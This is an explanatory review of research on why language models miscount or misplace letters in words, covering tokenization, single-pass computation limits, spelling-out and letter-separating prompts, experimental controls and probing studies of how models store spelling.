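# Spelling-out and letter-separating prompts as evidence about why language models fail at character tasks

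## What does a language model receive when it is asked about the letters in a word?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". There are three, but in 2024 GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, often answered two. Other models of its generation made similar mistakes when people asked them to find, remove or reverse the letters of a word. A model that makes these mistakes often answers correctly if the user types the word with spaces between its letters or tells the model to spell the word before answering. Researchers have used this improvement as evidence about why the errors happen, but they disagree about what it proves.

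Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, asked nine models to count a letter in each of 500 randomly chosen words. GPT-4o was right 82.4 percent of the time, and the other eight scored between 27.2 and 60.8 percent. Newer models have largely learned the stock question, although Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, report that recent models still make mistakes on small variants of it. Small open-weight models do much worse. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, all from 2024, scored close to the 33 percent expected from random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly gave the same answer, usually "1", whatever the word.

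### From letters to numbers

A language model receives numbers rather than letters. A separate program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often several letters long, and replaces each token with its number from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* gives an example. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. The number 15717 does not encode the fact that "berry" has five letters or that two of them are r's, so the model can learn the token's spelling only from its training text.

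Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes it, the method starts with a large collection of text split into bytes (for plain English, one byte per letter). It merges the most frequent pair of neighboring units into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and repeats. Frequent letter sequences become single tokens this way, while rare words stay in several pieces. To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the order it learned them, so a given text always yields the same tokens.

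Engineers accept that the model doesn't see individual letters because the alternatives have drawbacks. Xu and Ma explain that a vocabulary of whole words has no entries for new words, and a vocabulary of single characters makes every text several times longer, so it takes more computation to process. Subword tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words, are a compromise between the two.

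The tokenizer splits text according to frequency in the training text, not syllables, and the splits change with details that a human reader would hardly notice. Rabe and colleagues ran several variants of "strawberry" through GPT-4's tokenizer. A capital S changes the first token from "str" to "Str", which has a different number. An opening bracket joins the first letters to form the token "(str". In all capitals, the word splits into entirely different tokens, including "ERRY". The variants use 22 distinct tokens, and a model has to learn separately that each of these sequences stands for the same word with the same spelling. In GPT-4o's newer tokenizer, "strawberry" with a space in front of it is a single token.

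None of this makes counting impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) contains a short proof that the number of times a letter occurs in a word equals the sum of its occurrences in the word's tokens. For the r's in "strawberry", that gives

r("str") + r("aw") + r("berry") = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the count of every letter in every token and add up the counts for the tokens in a word, without handling the letters one by one. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces such a table and whether the model uses it when a user asks about a word's letters.

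### One pass, one token

The token numbers go through a stack of processing layers, and each run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. The software appends that token to the input and runs the stack again until the reply is complete. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, so each pass allows only a fixed number of sequential steps.

That limit affects counting. People count more than a few objects by moving from one to the next and adding one each time. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, point out that a model processes all positions of its input in parallel and can update an internal tally only as information passes from one layer to the next. A long enough list will therefore require more updates than the model's layers allow.

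A direct answer is one that the model gives at once, with no intermediate text. When the reply to the strawberry question begins with "3", a single forward pass had to do all of the work, from identifying the letters to settling on a number. The alternative is for the model to produce written steps before its answer, which researchers also call chain of thought. Each token that the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the text can hold a running total:

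s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3.

To write each entry, the model needs only the latest letter and the latest total, and the length of the word matters much less. Xu and Ma distinguish replies that reason first from replies that answer first and explain afterwards, and in the second kind the explanation comes too late to change the number. Since OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, many systems have produced written steps without being told to, so a plain question to a current chatbot does not necessarily test direct answering.

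### The same word in two prompts

Two changes to the request put individual letters into the text. A spelling-out prompt tells the model to write a word's letters one by one before it answers. Separated-letter input is a word typed with spaces, commas or other marks between its letters.

| | Spelling-out prompt | Separated-letter input |
|---|---|---|
| The user types | Spell "strawberry" letter by letter, then count the r's. | How many r's are in s t r a w b e r r y? |
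| The model receives, for the word | A few longer tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry" | Ten short tokens, each holding one letter |
| The model writes | s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y. There are 3. | 3 |
| The letters come from | The model | The user |

Once the model has finished spelling, the text in both cases contains ten letters as separate tokens. In the left-hand column, the model had to produce those letters from what it learned in training. If it writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, y", it will then correctly count the letters of a misspelled word. In the right-hand column, the user has typed the letters, so the model has no spelling to recall. A user can also combine the two methods by typing separated letters and asking the model to go through them in writing.

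When a user separates the letters of a word, a space or comma tends to fuse with a neighboring letter, so the model may receive a token for "space plus r" instead of a bare "r". Zhang and colleagues had to put every letter in quotation marks, with commas between them, to give each one its own token. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* reports a right answer from GPT-4o with plain spaces, but only mixed success with that approach in the past.

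A model can fail a character task at several stages. Retrieval means recovering which letters a token contains, and in what order. Counting computation means comparing those letters with the target and keeping a total. Other tasks require different computations, such as dropping a letter or reversing the sequence, followed by reassembly, which means joining the edited letters back into a word. To delete the "w" from "strawberry", a model has to recover the ten letters, leave one out, and write "straberry". If it writes the result in its usual multi-letter tokens, it has to choose tokens whose hidden spelling matches the edited letters, which amounts to retrieval in reverse.

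The stages can fail independently. Venkatesh (2026) reports in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* that models also miscount how often a whole word repeats in a list, a task in which no letters are hidden. In a viral chat reproduced in *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, ChatGPT was asked about the two halves of the word. It correctly found one r in "straw" and two in "berry" and added them to get three, but then maintained that "strawberry" had only two. One conversation is weak evidence, but here the model retrieved and added the counts correctly and still did not use the result.

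### Where the tricks came from

Users and researchers were working around tokens well before the strawberry question spread. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), included five tests with scrambled or altered words, such as turning "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably". Larger models generally did better on these tests, but no model of any size could reverse the letters of a word, even with 100 worked examples in the prompt. The paper's explanation was that the models' tokens covered about 0.7 of a word on average, so a model had to pull tokens apart before it could rearrange their letters.

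Putting spaces between the letters was the simpler of the two remedies. In *GPT-3 and concept extrapolation*, a 2022 discussion thread, one participant recalls doing this for anagrams to force the tokenizer to encode each letter separately. He says only that it seemed to help.

The spelling-out prompt gained a wider audience on May 15, 2022, when Peter Welinder, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted a thread about GPT-3's trouble with reversing words. Yuvi (2022), in *Teaching EleutherAI's GPTJ-6B to reason*, quotes it. Welinder's explanation was that GPT-3 "doesn't see the world the way we humans do", and his remedy was to teach it to reason through the task. The participants in *GPT-3 and concept extrapolation* linked to his thread and reproduced a prompt that follows the same method, with "alphabet" as its worked example:

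1. Add spaces between the letters: a l p h a b e t.
2. Number them from 1 to 8, so that the list begins with 1:a and 2:l and ends with 8:t.
3. Reverse the numbered list, so that it runs from 8:t back to 1:a.
4. Remove the numbers: t e b a h p l a.
5. Merge the letters in stages: te ba hp la, then teba hpla, then tebahpla.

All three stages are visible here. The first line retrieves the letters, the middle lines reverse them, and the last line joins them into groups of two and then four before forming the whole eight-letter word. The numbers seem to matter too. Another participant had trained a small model, GPT-Neo-125M, on letter sequences followed by their reversals, and it learned the pattern only after he put numbers between the letters.

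These early reports are anecdotes, and not all of them describe successes. The person who posted the "alphabet" prompt wanted GPT-3 to reverse every word of a phrase, but on that larger task the model reordered and altered the words instead. Yuvi used the same method with GPT-J-6B, a much smaller model, to find words such as "insomnia" in a jumble of letters. It worked where plain examples had failed, though he describes his examples as cherry-picked.

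The post *The “spelling miracle”* tested the retrieval stage in isolation and more systematically. Its prompt gave the spelling of " table" in hyphenated capitals, T-A-B-L-E, and had the model continue the pattern for another token. When this was repeated for about 60 percent of GPT-3's vocabulary, one version of the model spelled the token correctly roughly 85 percent of the time. It had learned how most of those tokens are spelled even though it had received almost all of its training text as numbers.

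### A dispute over tokenization

If models can spell most words and still miscount their letters, it is unclear how much the tokenizer contributes to the errors. Zhang and colleagues hold it largely responsible. They argue that a model of GPT-4's size has enough layers to count to ten internally, so its errors on a ten-letter word must have another cause, which they identify as tokens whose letters the model cannot reliably identify. Xu and Ma reject this explanation outright because the models they tested counted no better when given single letters.

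Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, a large collection of questions about the letters in words, list three research teams that treat tokenization as crucial and two that treat it as insignificant. They also observe that Zhang's team and Xu and Ma reached opposite conclusions using the same kind of intervention. Both inserted extra characters between the letters, which exposes the letters but also makes the input longer and unlike the models' training text.

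## What can a change of prompt reveal about the source of an error?

Before giving their results, Xu and Ma state that the tokenization explanation is correct if models count noticeably better with characters than with subwords, and wrong if accuracy stays the same or falls. But a correct count after a model spells out a word does not prove that tokenization caused its earlier miscount, though users often draw that conclusion. Unchanged or lower accuracy does not disprove the tokenization explanation either, because a model may have trouble both recovering letters and counting them, and showing it the letters would solve only the first problem.

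### Two changes at once

Spelling a word out makes its letters visible and also gives the model more forward passes before it answers. Suppose one model can recover the letters of "strawberry" in a single pass but cannot also count how many match a given letter in that pass. A second model counts well but can recover the letters only by writing them down one at a time. Both models fail when asked for the count directly and succeed after spelling the word, so an observer cannot tell from the improvement alone which problem a model had.

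Written steps may also help a model use a count it has already computed. Venkatesh could read the correct count of repeated words from some models' internal activations even though those models gave wrong answers. Once a model has written a running total, the final pass only needs to copy it. So when an experiment changes only the prompt, an improvement attributed to "computation" could come from better counting, better use of the count, or both.

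### Four conditions

To separate the two changes, an experimenter has to make them one at a time. That takes four conditions: the whole word or separated letters, each with a direct answer or written steps. Every word in the test goes through all four, which allows these comparisons:

- Whole word against separated letters, both with direct answers. The difference is what visible letters are worth when the model has to count in a single pass.
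- Separated letters with a direct answer against separated letters with written steps. The user supplies the letters both times, so the difference comes from the writing.
- Whole word against separated letters, both with written steps. The difference is mainly the cost of the model's own spelling mistakes.
- Whole word with a direct answer against whole word with written steps. This is the popular demonstration, and it changes both things together.

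*Counting on Thinking* (2026) includes a strict version of the comparison, in which only the written reasoning varies. The model receives one letter per turn, and its reply is fixed as "wait" until the last letter. The trial then splits into two branches, one where the model answers at once and one where it reasons first. Because both branches share the same history, the researchers can attribute a difference between them to the reasoning.

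If two conditions both use written steps, the steps must follow the same procedure. A model that writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y" and then "3" has spelled the word but still had to count in one pass, whereas a model that writes a total after each letter did not. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, strings of 30 to 40 separated letters and asked for the number of a's. It was right 34.9 percent of the time with a general instruction to think step by step, and 56.1 percent of the time with an instruction to update a counter at every letter.

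Experimenters also need to check that a model asked for a direct answer doesn't write out its working first. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked several models to count items and reply with a bare number. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning mode off, wrote out its counting in prose in 400 of 460 replies. An instruction may also not be enough to stop models that normally reason before they answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) suppressed the reasoning of one such model, Kimi K2.5, by starting its reply with an empty reasoning block that was already closed.

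### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They give the share of letter-counting questions that an imaginary model answers correctly in each condition.

| | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole word | 60% | 90% |
| Separated letters | 70% | 96% |

Supplying the letters without allowing any written steps raises accuracy by only 10 points, while allowing written steps when the letters are already visible adds 26. The popular demonstration raises accuracy from 60 to 90 percent, and a user who tries only that may wrongly attribute all 30 points to tokenization.

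The full improvement, from 60 to 96 percent, is 36 points, and the order of the two changes affects how they share it. If the letters come first, they add 10 points and the written steps add 26. If the written steps come first, they add 30 points and the letters add 6. In either order, at least 6 points go to retrieval and at least 26 to computation. The other 4 are ambiguous:

(70 − 60) − (96 − 90) = 4.

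Such an overlap can arise when either remedy alone is enough for some words. Suppose the model can recover a word's letters in one pass, or count them in one pass, but cannot do both in the same pass. Supplying the letters fixes the error, and so does letting the model write out steps. It makes little sense to ask which job caused the failure, since the model failed only because it had to do both at once.

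The size and even the direction of the overlap depend on the unit of measurement. In direct answers, separating the letters reduces the error rate from 40 to 30 percent, which removes a quarter of the errors. With written steps, it reduces the rate from 10 to 4 percent, which removes 60 percent of them. Separating the letters therefore helps less with written steps when measured in percentage points, but more when measured by the share of errors removed. Reporting all four accuracies lets readers do the calculation either way, which a single figure for "the share due to tokenization" does not.

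Even with separated letters and written steps, the model gets 4 percent of the questions wrong, and the four accuracies cannot show why.

### When the model misspells the word

When a model spells a word before counting, the spelling is there in the reply and a researcher can check it. That makes it possible to split the model's accuracy into two parts:

P(correct) = P(spelling right) × P(correct given right spelling) + P(spelling wrong) × P(correct given wrong spelling).

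To continue the invented example, suppose the model spells 88 percent of the words correctly. It then counts correctly in 96 percent of those cases, and in 46 percent of the cases where its spelling is wrong. This gives

0.88 × 0.96 + 0.12 × 0.46 ≈ 0.845 + 0.055 = 0.90.

The last term contributes more than 5 points here, because the model sometimes spells a word wrongly and still gives the right count. Setting that term to zero and working back from 90 and 96 percent would give an estimate of about 94 percent of words spelled correctly, when the true figure was 88.

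A model can misspell a word and still answer correctly, for several reasons. The mistake may not involve the letter being counted. For example, "strawbrry" is missing an e but still has three r's. Two mistakes can also cancel out, as when the model leaves out an r and then counts another one twice. Or the model may ignore the letters it has written and answer from something else it has learned. Researchers test for this by altering those letters.

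Lucky guesses also matter, because the right answer is often "1". In Xu and Ma's 500 words, the letter in question occurs at least once and 1.22 times on average, so at most 22 percent of the words contain it more than once. A program that always answered "1" would therefore have scored at least 78 percent, and eight of their nine models scored lower than that. A test set with more repeated letters would make guessing less useful and the last term smaller.

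Scoring the spelling can be hard when a model writes out the string more than once. Zhang and colleagues quote a reply from GPT-4o mini about a string of 19 letters, six of them a's. The model first copied the string with one a missing. It then listed the letters again, with all six a's but extra b's, and answered 5. The answer matches the first copy but not the second, so a researcher needs a rule for which copy to score.

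The formula describes correlations and doesn't establish causes. The words a model spells correctly are probably shorter and more common than the rest, which would also make their letters easier to count. P(correct given right spelling) may therefore be higher than the model's accuracy when a user supplies the letters of every word. The invented example sets both at 96 percent for simplicity, but a real experiment would have to compare them on the same words.

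### Confounds and controls

Separating a word's letters does more than make them visible, and each of the other changes can raise or lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to retrieval.

Separating a word's letters may also improve accuracy because it adds tokens, which give the model more positions at which to compute. In *Reading Between the Dots*, meaningless filler such as dots improved direct answers to several kinds of problem, but only when it stood between the question and the answer. Kimi K2.5's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7 to 39.2 percent when it first wrote 25 dots. *Think Fast* (2026) reports no overall benefit from between 10 and 1,000 filler numbers, though one extra copy of the question helped some models slightly. Neither result comes from letter counting, so an experimenter can't assume that the effect there is zero. An experimenter can control for length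 by keeping the word whole and adding as many meaningless tokens, in the same place, as separating the letters would add. If accuracy rises as much as it does with separated letters, the improvement from separating them is not evidence about retrieval.

Written steps also make the output longer, and this effect is harder to control for. According to *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), a prompt for longer reasoning changes what the model writes as well as how much. Extra text does not guarantee better counting. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, using sequences of identical items. The median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on, yet the median change in how far the models could count was zero. Their explanation is that a note made partway through a row of identical items cannot be tied to a particular place in the row. The letters of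 a word usually vary more, which makes places easier to identify, so a running total is more likely to help. Having the model write dots in place of letters would test whether the extra length alone helps.

Uzan and Pinter avoid added length by leaving the words unchanged and relating accuracy to the words' properties. For counting a given letter, the average correlation with accuracy was −0.05 for the number of tokens, −0.21 for the length of the word and −0.31 for the true count. This is useful evidence against a simple link between tokens and errors, but it can't replace an experiment, since words that split into more tokens also tend to be longer and rarer. Results of this type can also conflict. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* found that models count letters better in words with fewer tokens. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models counting the items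 in a list did better on random strings that used about four times as many tokens per item, but those strings were also easier to tell apart.

Separating letters may make them easier to retrieve, but the unfamiliar format may also make the rest of the prompt harder to process. If the two effects cancel, the experimenter will see no change despite a real benefit. *Broken Tokens?* tested models on ordinary text cut into single-character tokens, with nothing inserted between them. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, kept about 79 percent of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks, and it was close to chance at telling a correctly spelled word in this form from a real misspelling. A suitable control uses the same format in a task that does not depend on spelling. Xu and Ma did this with the sentiment of movie reviews and saw only a small drop, which suggests that the format alone does not explain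 why their models' counting did not improve.

The choice of separator can affect accuracy even when the task doesn't require retrieving letters from inside a token. Venkatesh asked models to count ten repetitions of "apple", each a single token. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B were wrong when spaces separated the words and right when commas did. He reports this as a change from 0 to 100 percent, although each figure rests on a single prompt that gave the same output every time. Dai and Fan provide broader evidence. One model could count a's reliably up to 89 when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 with section signs (§). Across 16 models, the number of tokens per item explained about 1 percent of such variation within a model. Experimenters can control for the effect of separators by testing the same ones on items that are already single tokens. If changing the separator improves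 that task too, at least some of the improvement doesn't come from better letter retrieval.

When a separator merges with a letter into one token, the model still has to know which letter that token contains. Quotation marks around each letter prevent this, but they lengthen the prompt and any written steps that repeat the list. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra length is why Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, counted less accurately with quoted letters than with commas. Researchers who can choose the input tokens can use a cleaner control by feeding in the word as single-letter tokens without separators. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) explains that every version decodes to the same string, so a difference in the output must come from how the text was divided. In *Broken Tokens?*, this method improved Llama 3.1 8B's letter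 counting by seven points but lowered its scores on most of the standard benchmarks. The input also uses more tokens and is unfamiliar to the model, so the other controls are still needed.

Even when every letter has its own token, the letter in the question may be a different token from the same letter in the list. If the question asks for the number of "r" in "s t r a w b e r r y", for example, the "r" in the question may have no leading space, while each "r" in the list has one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quoted letters work well partly because identical tokens are easier for the model to match, but they did not test this separately. An experimenter can write the target exactly as it appears in the list, check with the tokenizer that the tokens match, and then repeat the test with a deliberate mismatch to see how much accuracy drops, if at all.

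The wording of the question also needs a control. Xu and Ma tried five simple phrasings of the same letter-counting question. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 82.4 to 93.4 percent, and Llama 3 8B's from 24.6 to 55.4 percent. Both ranges are wider than the 10-point gain from separating letters for direct answers in the invented example. If the whole-word and separated-letter questions are phrased differently, the phrasing alone could produce a gap of that size. Using the same set of phrasings in all four conditions, and averaging over them, keeps an effect of phrasing from being mistaken for an effect of separating the letters.

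## How accurately can models retrieve the letters of a word?

A spelling-out prompt helps little if the model misspells the word, and models differ widely in how often they do this. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested four open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, each with roughly seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41 percent of its test items correctly, and Amber-6.7B only 58.86 percent.

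The test items were single lowercase tokens from each model's own vocabulary, at least five letters long and of the kind that begins a word. Hiraoka and Inui left out words made of several tokens because the split can reveal letters. If a tokenizer cuts "tokens" into "token" and "s", the model can produce the final s without knowing any of the letters in "token". This left 6,130 tokens for Amber and 47,833 for Gemma-7B, including fragments such as "somew" and "immedi". Each model had a different list, so the scores do not strictly rank the models.

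Each prompt gave three worked examples, beginning with "hello : h e l l o", and then a new token such as "libert". An answer with one missing or extra letter counted as wrong. All four models got the first letter right more than 94 percent of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter but was still above 70 percent at the fifth.

Hiraoka and Inui found that accuracy was fairly flat from five-letter to 14-letter tokens. This is surprising because, if every letter had the same independent chance of error, a model that spelled 96 percent of five-letter tokens correctly would spell only about 89 percent of 14-letter tokens correctly (0.96^(14/5) ≈ 0.89). The errors therefore probably cluster in particular tokens that a model has learned badly.

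### When the letters become readable

The first thing a model does with a token's number is look up its embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token in the layers that follow. A token's spelling never depends on the surrounding text, so the embedding is an obvious place to store it. Hiraoka and Inui used probes to check whether it is there:

1. They took the embedding of every token on the list and labeled it with the token's first letter.
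2. They trained a small neural network on 90 percent of the tokens to predict that letter from the embedding.
3. They tested the network on the other 10 percent, which it had not seen, and repeated the procedure ten times.
4. They did the same for the second, third, fourth and fifth letters, with a separate network for each.
5. They then replaced the embedding with the model's internal activations after each layer, at the last position before the letter in question. For the third letter of "token", the input ended in "token : t o", and the probe had to give "k".

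In the three models with large vocabularies, probes on the embeddings identified the first letter more than 80 percent of the time. The probes did worse at each later letter and fell further behind the model's own spelling. Amber's embeddings revealed little even about the first letter.

In most of the models, probes predicted the letters with fair accuracy from early-layer activations. Accuracy dropped in the middle layers, then jumped at what Hiraoka and Inui call the "breakthrough" layer, which is about 45 percent of the way through LLaMA3-8B. By the final layer, the probes were about as accurate as the model's written spelling. The jump came at roughly the same layer when slashes replaced the spaces between letters, though it was smaller in Amber than in the other models.

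Two further measurements suggest what happens there. Models use attention to draw on earlier positions in the text, and in three of the four models, attention to the token being spelled peaked at the breakthrough layer. Hiraoka and Inui also switched off the 100 neurons that contributed most to each letter position in LLaMA3-8B. Accuracy fell only modestly for the first two letters but substantially from the third onward. This is stronger evidence than the probes because it shows that the model's spelling depends on those neurons.

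However, the comparison between embeddings and later layers is not quite even, because activations in later layers also reflect the letters already written, while the embedding reflects only the token. English spelling makes some letters much more likely than others after "t o", and some of the improvement may come from such patterns. Probes can also miss information. Hiraoka and Inui tested theirs on new tokens, so the probes could find a letter only if the model represents it in a similar way across many tokens.

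Hiraoka and Inui conclude that spelling is a learned task rather than a simple extraction of letters from the embedding. Some form of lookup is still possible, because the model must have memorized the letters somewhere, perhaps in its later layers. But their results count against a single lookup that retrieves the whole spelling. The model seems to recover one letter per forward pass, using the letters it has already written to keep track of its place in the word.

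### Spelling in order and naming one letter

A model can spell nearly all words correctly and still do badly on simple questions about their letters. In *EXECUTE*, a benchmark of spelling and editing tasks, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025) report that Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, spelled 99.5 percent of English words correctly. When asked whether a word contained a given letter, it was right 75.7 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

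Models also have difficulty naming the letter at a given position. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the largest models, probes identified the last letter of a word with 99 to 100 percent accuracy, and the models' own answers were nearly as accurate. For a letter at a numbered position, such as the third, the best probe in any of the models was only about 67 percent accurate. The models' answers were, on average, about as accurate as the probes at every size, so there is little sign that the models had found the right letter and failed to report it.

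The difference probably comes from how each task specifies the letter. When a model spelling "token" has written "t o", it needs the letter that comes next. To name the fourth letter directly, it has to turn the number four into a position inside the token in one pass, with no letters in the text to guide it. If a word spans several tokens, the model also has to do arithmetic. To find the seventh letter of "strawberry" from the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", it has to know that the first two tokens hold five letters, subtract five from seven, and take the second letter of "berry".

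Token lengths may not be readily available for that calculation. Acharya and colleagues could read a word's length from its tokens no better than they could guess it from the set of letters in the word. They could read the length clearly only at the position where the answer was due, after the prompt had asked for it.

Training text may also matter, since it presumably contains many words spelled out in order and few sentences about a word's seventh letter. Relatedly, Hiraoka and Inui attribute models' spelling to heuristics specific to that task, which they do not expect to carry over to unfamiliar tasks such as spelling backwards.

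### What the model stores with the word

When a probe finds a letter just before the answer, the model may have stored the letter with the word or worked it out in response to the prompt. To distinguish these possibilities, Acharya and colleagues put the same word into a prompt that asks for a letter, such as *The last letter of the word "cat" is*, and into a sentence that doesn't, *The word "cat" appears in this sentence.* In the second sentence, they applied the probe to the word's own tokens.

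A program that used no language model, given only a word's length and which letters it contained but not their order, guessed the last letter correctly about 55 percent of the time. Probes on the word's tokens were 31 percentage points more accurate on average, and they beat the program in all 16 models. About 70 percent of that advantage was present in the embedding. The advantage did not grow reliably with model size.

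Asking the question added a second signal at the answer position, mainly in the later half of the layers. Unlike the first, this signal grew with model size. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, a probe could read the last letter less well from the answer position than from the word's own tokens (26 points above the guess, against 31). In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it could read the letter better from the answer position (43 against 34). The larger models don't appear to store spelling much better than the small ones, but more of the information is readable at the answer position. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the extra signal comes from computation, from combining several tokens, or from a change of format that makes the letter easier for a probe to read.

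Acharya and colleagues' result for embeddings looks more favorable than Hiraoka and Inui's, perhaps partly because of the choice of words. Acharya and colleagues tested their probes on new words, but a new word can end in a token that also ended words in the training set. If a probe has already learned that a common token ends in "g", it doesn't need to read the token's spelling. Hiraoka and Inui avoided this by testing single tokens, each of which appeared only once. The last letter is also unusually predictable, since so many English words end in "-s", "-ed" or "-ly".

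### How models learn spellings that they never see

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained small models under controlled conditions to find out where models' knowledge of letters comes from. Their main model, nanoGPT, learned from about 13 billion tokens of web text. They trained probes on its embeddings to predict whether a token contains a given letter. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so they matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter so that guessing would score 50 percent.

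NanoGPT's embeddings gave 66.7 percent accuracy, compared with 75.5 percent for GPT-2 and 84.0 percent for GPT-J, two larger public models. NanoGPT's accuracy was 80.4 percent for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3 percent for tokens of seven letters or more. Its overall accuracy rose from 61.4 percent at the first checkpoint to 66.7 percent at the end of training.

Models get some of their knowledge of letters from the tokenizer. Sato and Sasano replaced every letter in the training text with a random one, which destroyed the English but kept the spaces. With whole words as tokens, accuracy fell to 50 percent, as expected of a model that had learned nothing about letters. With byte-pair encoding it was 58.2 percent, because the tokenizer joins some pairs of letters earlier than others, and a pair it joins late is more likely to be split between two tokens. Which tokens follow each other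 therefore depends partly on the letters at their edges. In a second test with a purpose-built tokenizer, accuracy was 62.4 percent. It dropped to 50.1 percent when Sato and Sasano swapped the tokens for random ones of the same length, which removed this dependence.

English spelling conventions are another source. The letters "ck", for example, rarely begin a word and usually follow a short vowel. To isolate such patterns, Sato and Sasano cut words into groups of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". Probes were right 80.3 percent of the time for tokens inside a word, where the preceding token limits what can follow, and 50.1 percent of the time for tokens at the start of a word.

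Meaning and grammar also help models retrieve letters. For example, "slip", "slide" and "slope" share letters and a sense of sliding, and the ending "-ed" marks the past tense. In models that used whole words as tokens, removing either kind of cue lowered accuracy by three or four points from a baseline of 61.2.

These cues are indirect, and they seem better suited to teaching a model that "berry" contains an r than that it contains two. They also don't explain how models learn the first letter of a word. In the random text, the model trained with the purpose-built tokenizer learned almost nothing about the first letter, with accuracy at 49.8 percent, compared with 90.6 percent for the third letter of the same tokens. Yet Hiraoka and Inui could read the first letter better than any other from the embeddings of much larger models. Those models must learn it from something else, possibly alphabetical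 lists or acronyms. Sato and Sasano acknowledge that they did not remove word lists and explicit spelling rules from their ordinary training text.

Rabe and colleagues bypass this indirect learning by building the spelling into the embedding. They add smaller embeddings of the token's first 16 bytes, each marked with its position, to the token's usual embedding. Models with 40 million to 800 million parameters improved on both spelling tasks and standard benchmarks. Because the method changes how the model retrieves letters but not the prompt, it avoids many of the confounds of separating letters.

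### Finding a letter and counting it

In CharBench, Uzan and Pinter compare questions about how many letters a word contains with questions about where those letters are. They drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a public text collection and tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on four tasks. The last two columns give the correlation, averaged across models, between a correct answer and two properties of the tokens.

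| Task | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o | Number of tokens in the word | Length of the token holding the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | s in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% | −0.05 | – |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% | −0.14 | – |
| Find the first occurrence | e in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find the last occurrence | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% | −0.04 | −0.15 |

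The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 has the same accuracies and correlations as the earlier preprint, but it describes the sample differently. The preprint mentioned "over 10,000 words". The conference version also omits Uzan and Pinter's earlier suggestion that developers might have patched letter counting after the publicity of 2024.

Models did far better at counting a letter than at finding one, but this doesn't show that they have more information about how often letters occur than about where they are. Guessing "1" often gives the right count, and guessing any single position would be right less often. The location questions also use positions numbered from zero, so a model that found the right letter but started from one would get the answer wrong.

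The number of tokens in a word predicted errors in finding a letter no better than it predicted errors in counting a letter's occurrences. The length of the token containing the letter was a better predictor. In GPT-4o, the best model tested, it correlated with accuracy more strongly than the other five properties Uzan and Pinter examined, at −0.25 for finding the letter's first occurrence and −0.26 for the last. This fits the idea that a long token hides the positions of its letters, and it explains how tokenization can affect accuracy even when the number of tokens does not.

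The relationship is still weak. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in whether an answer is right, and some of that may reflect word length, since long tokens can only occur in long words. Averaged over all seven models, the letter's position was a better predictor of errors in finding the first occurrence, and word length was a better predictor for the last. Three of the weaker models were noticeably better at finding the last occurrence when it was near the end of the word. They may have been guessing high numbers, since Uzan and Pinter found that models tended to answer too high on this task.

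### Why repeated letters cause trouble

In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), Fu, Ferrando and colleagues asked eight models how many times each letter appears in each of 10,000 randomly chosen words. They marked a word wrong if any of its counts was wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17 percent of the words. Four models with between 7 and 11 billion parameters failed on 63 to 74 percent.

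Word frequency had almost no correlation with errors (−0.05 to 0.02 across models), although the frequencies came from a public collection of text rather than the models' training data. Errors correlated modestly with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30), more strongly with the number of letters (0.40 to 0.59), and most strongly with the number of letters that repeated earlier ones (0.45 to 0.72). Part of the effect of length comes from the scoring method, because a model has more counts to get wrong when a word has more distinct letters.

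When a letter occurred once, the models usually counted it correctly. Errors rose steeply for letters that occurred twice, and most models could not reliably count letters that occurred more than twice. The models rarely listed letters that were absent from the word. Fu and colleagues conclude that models can recognize letters but have trouble counting them, and that tokenization is not the main problem.

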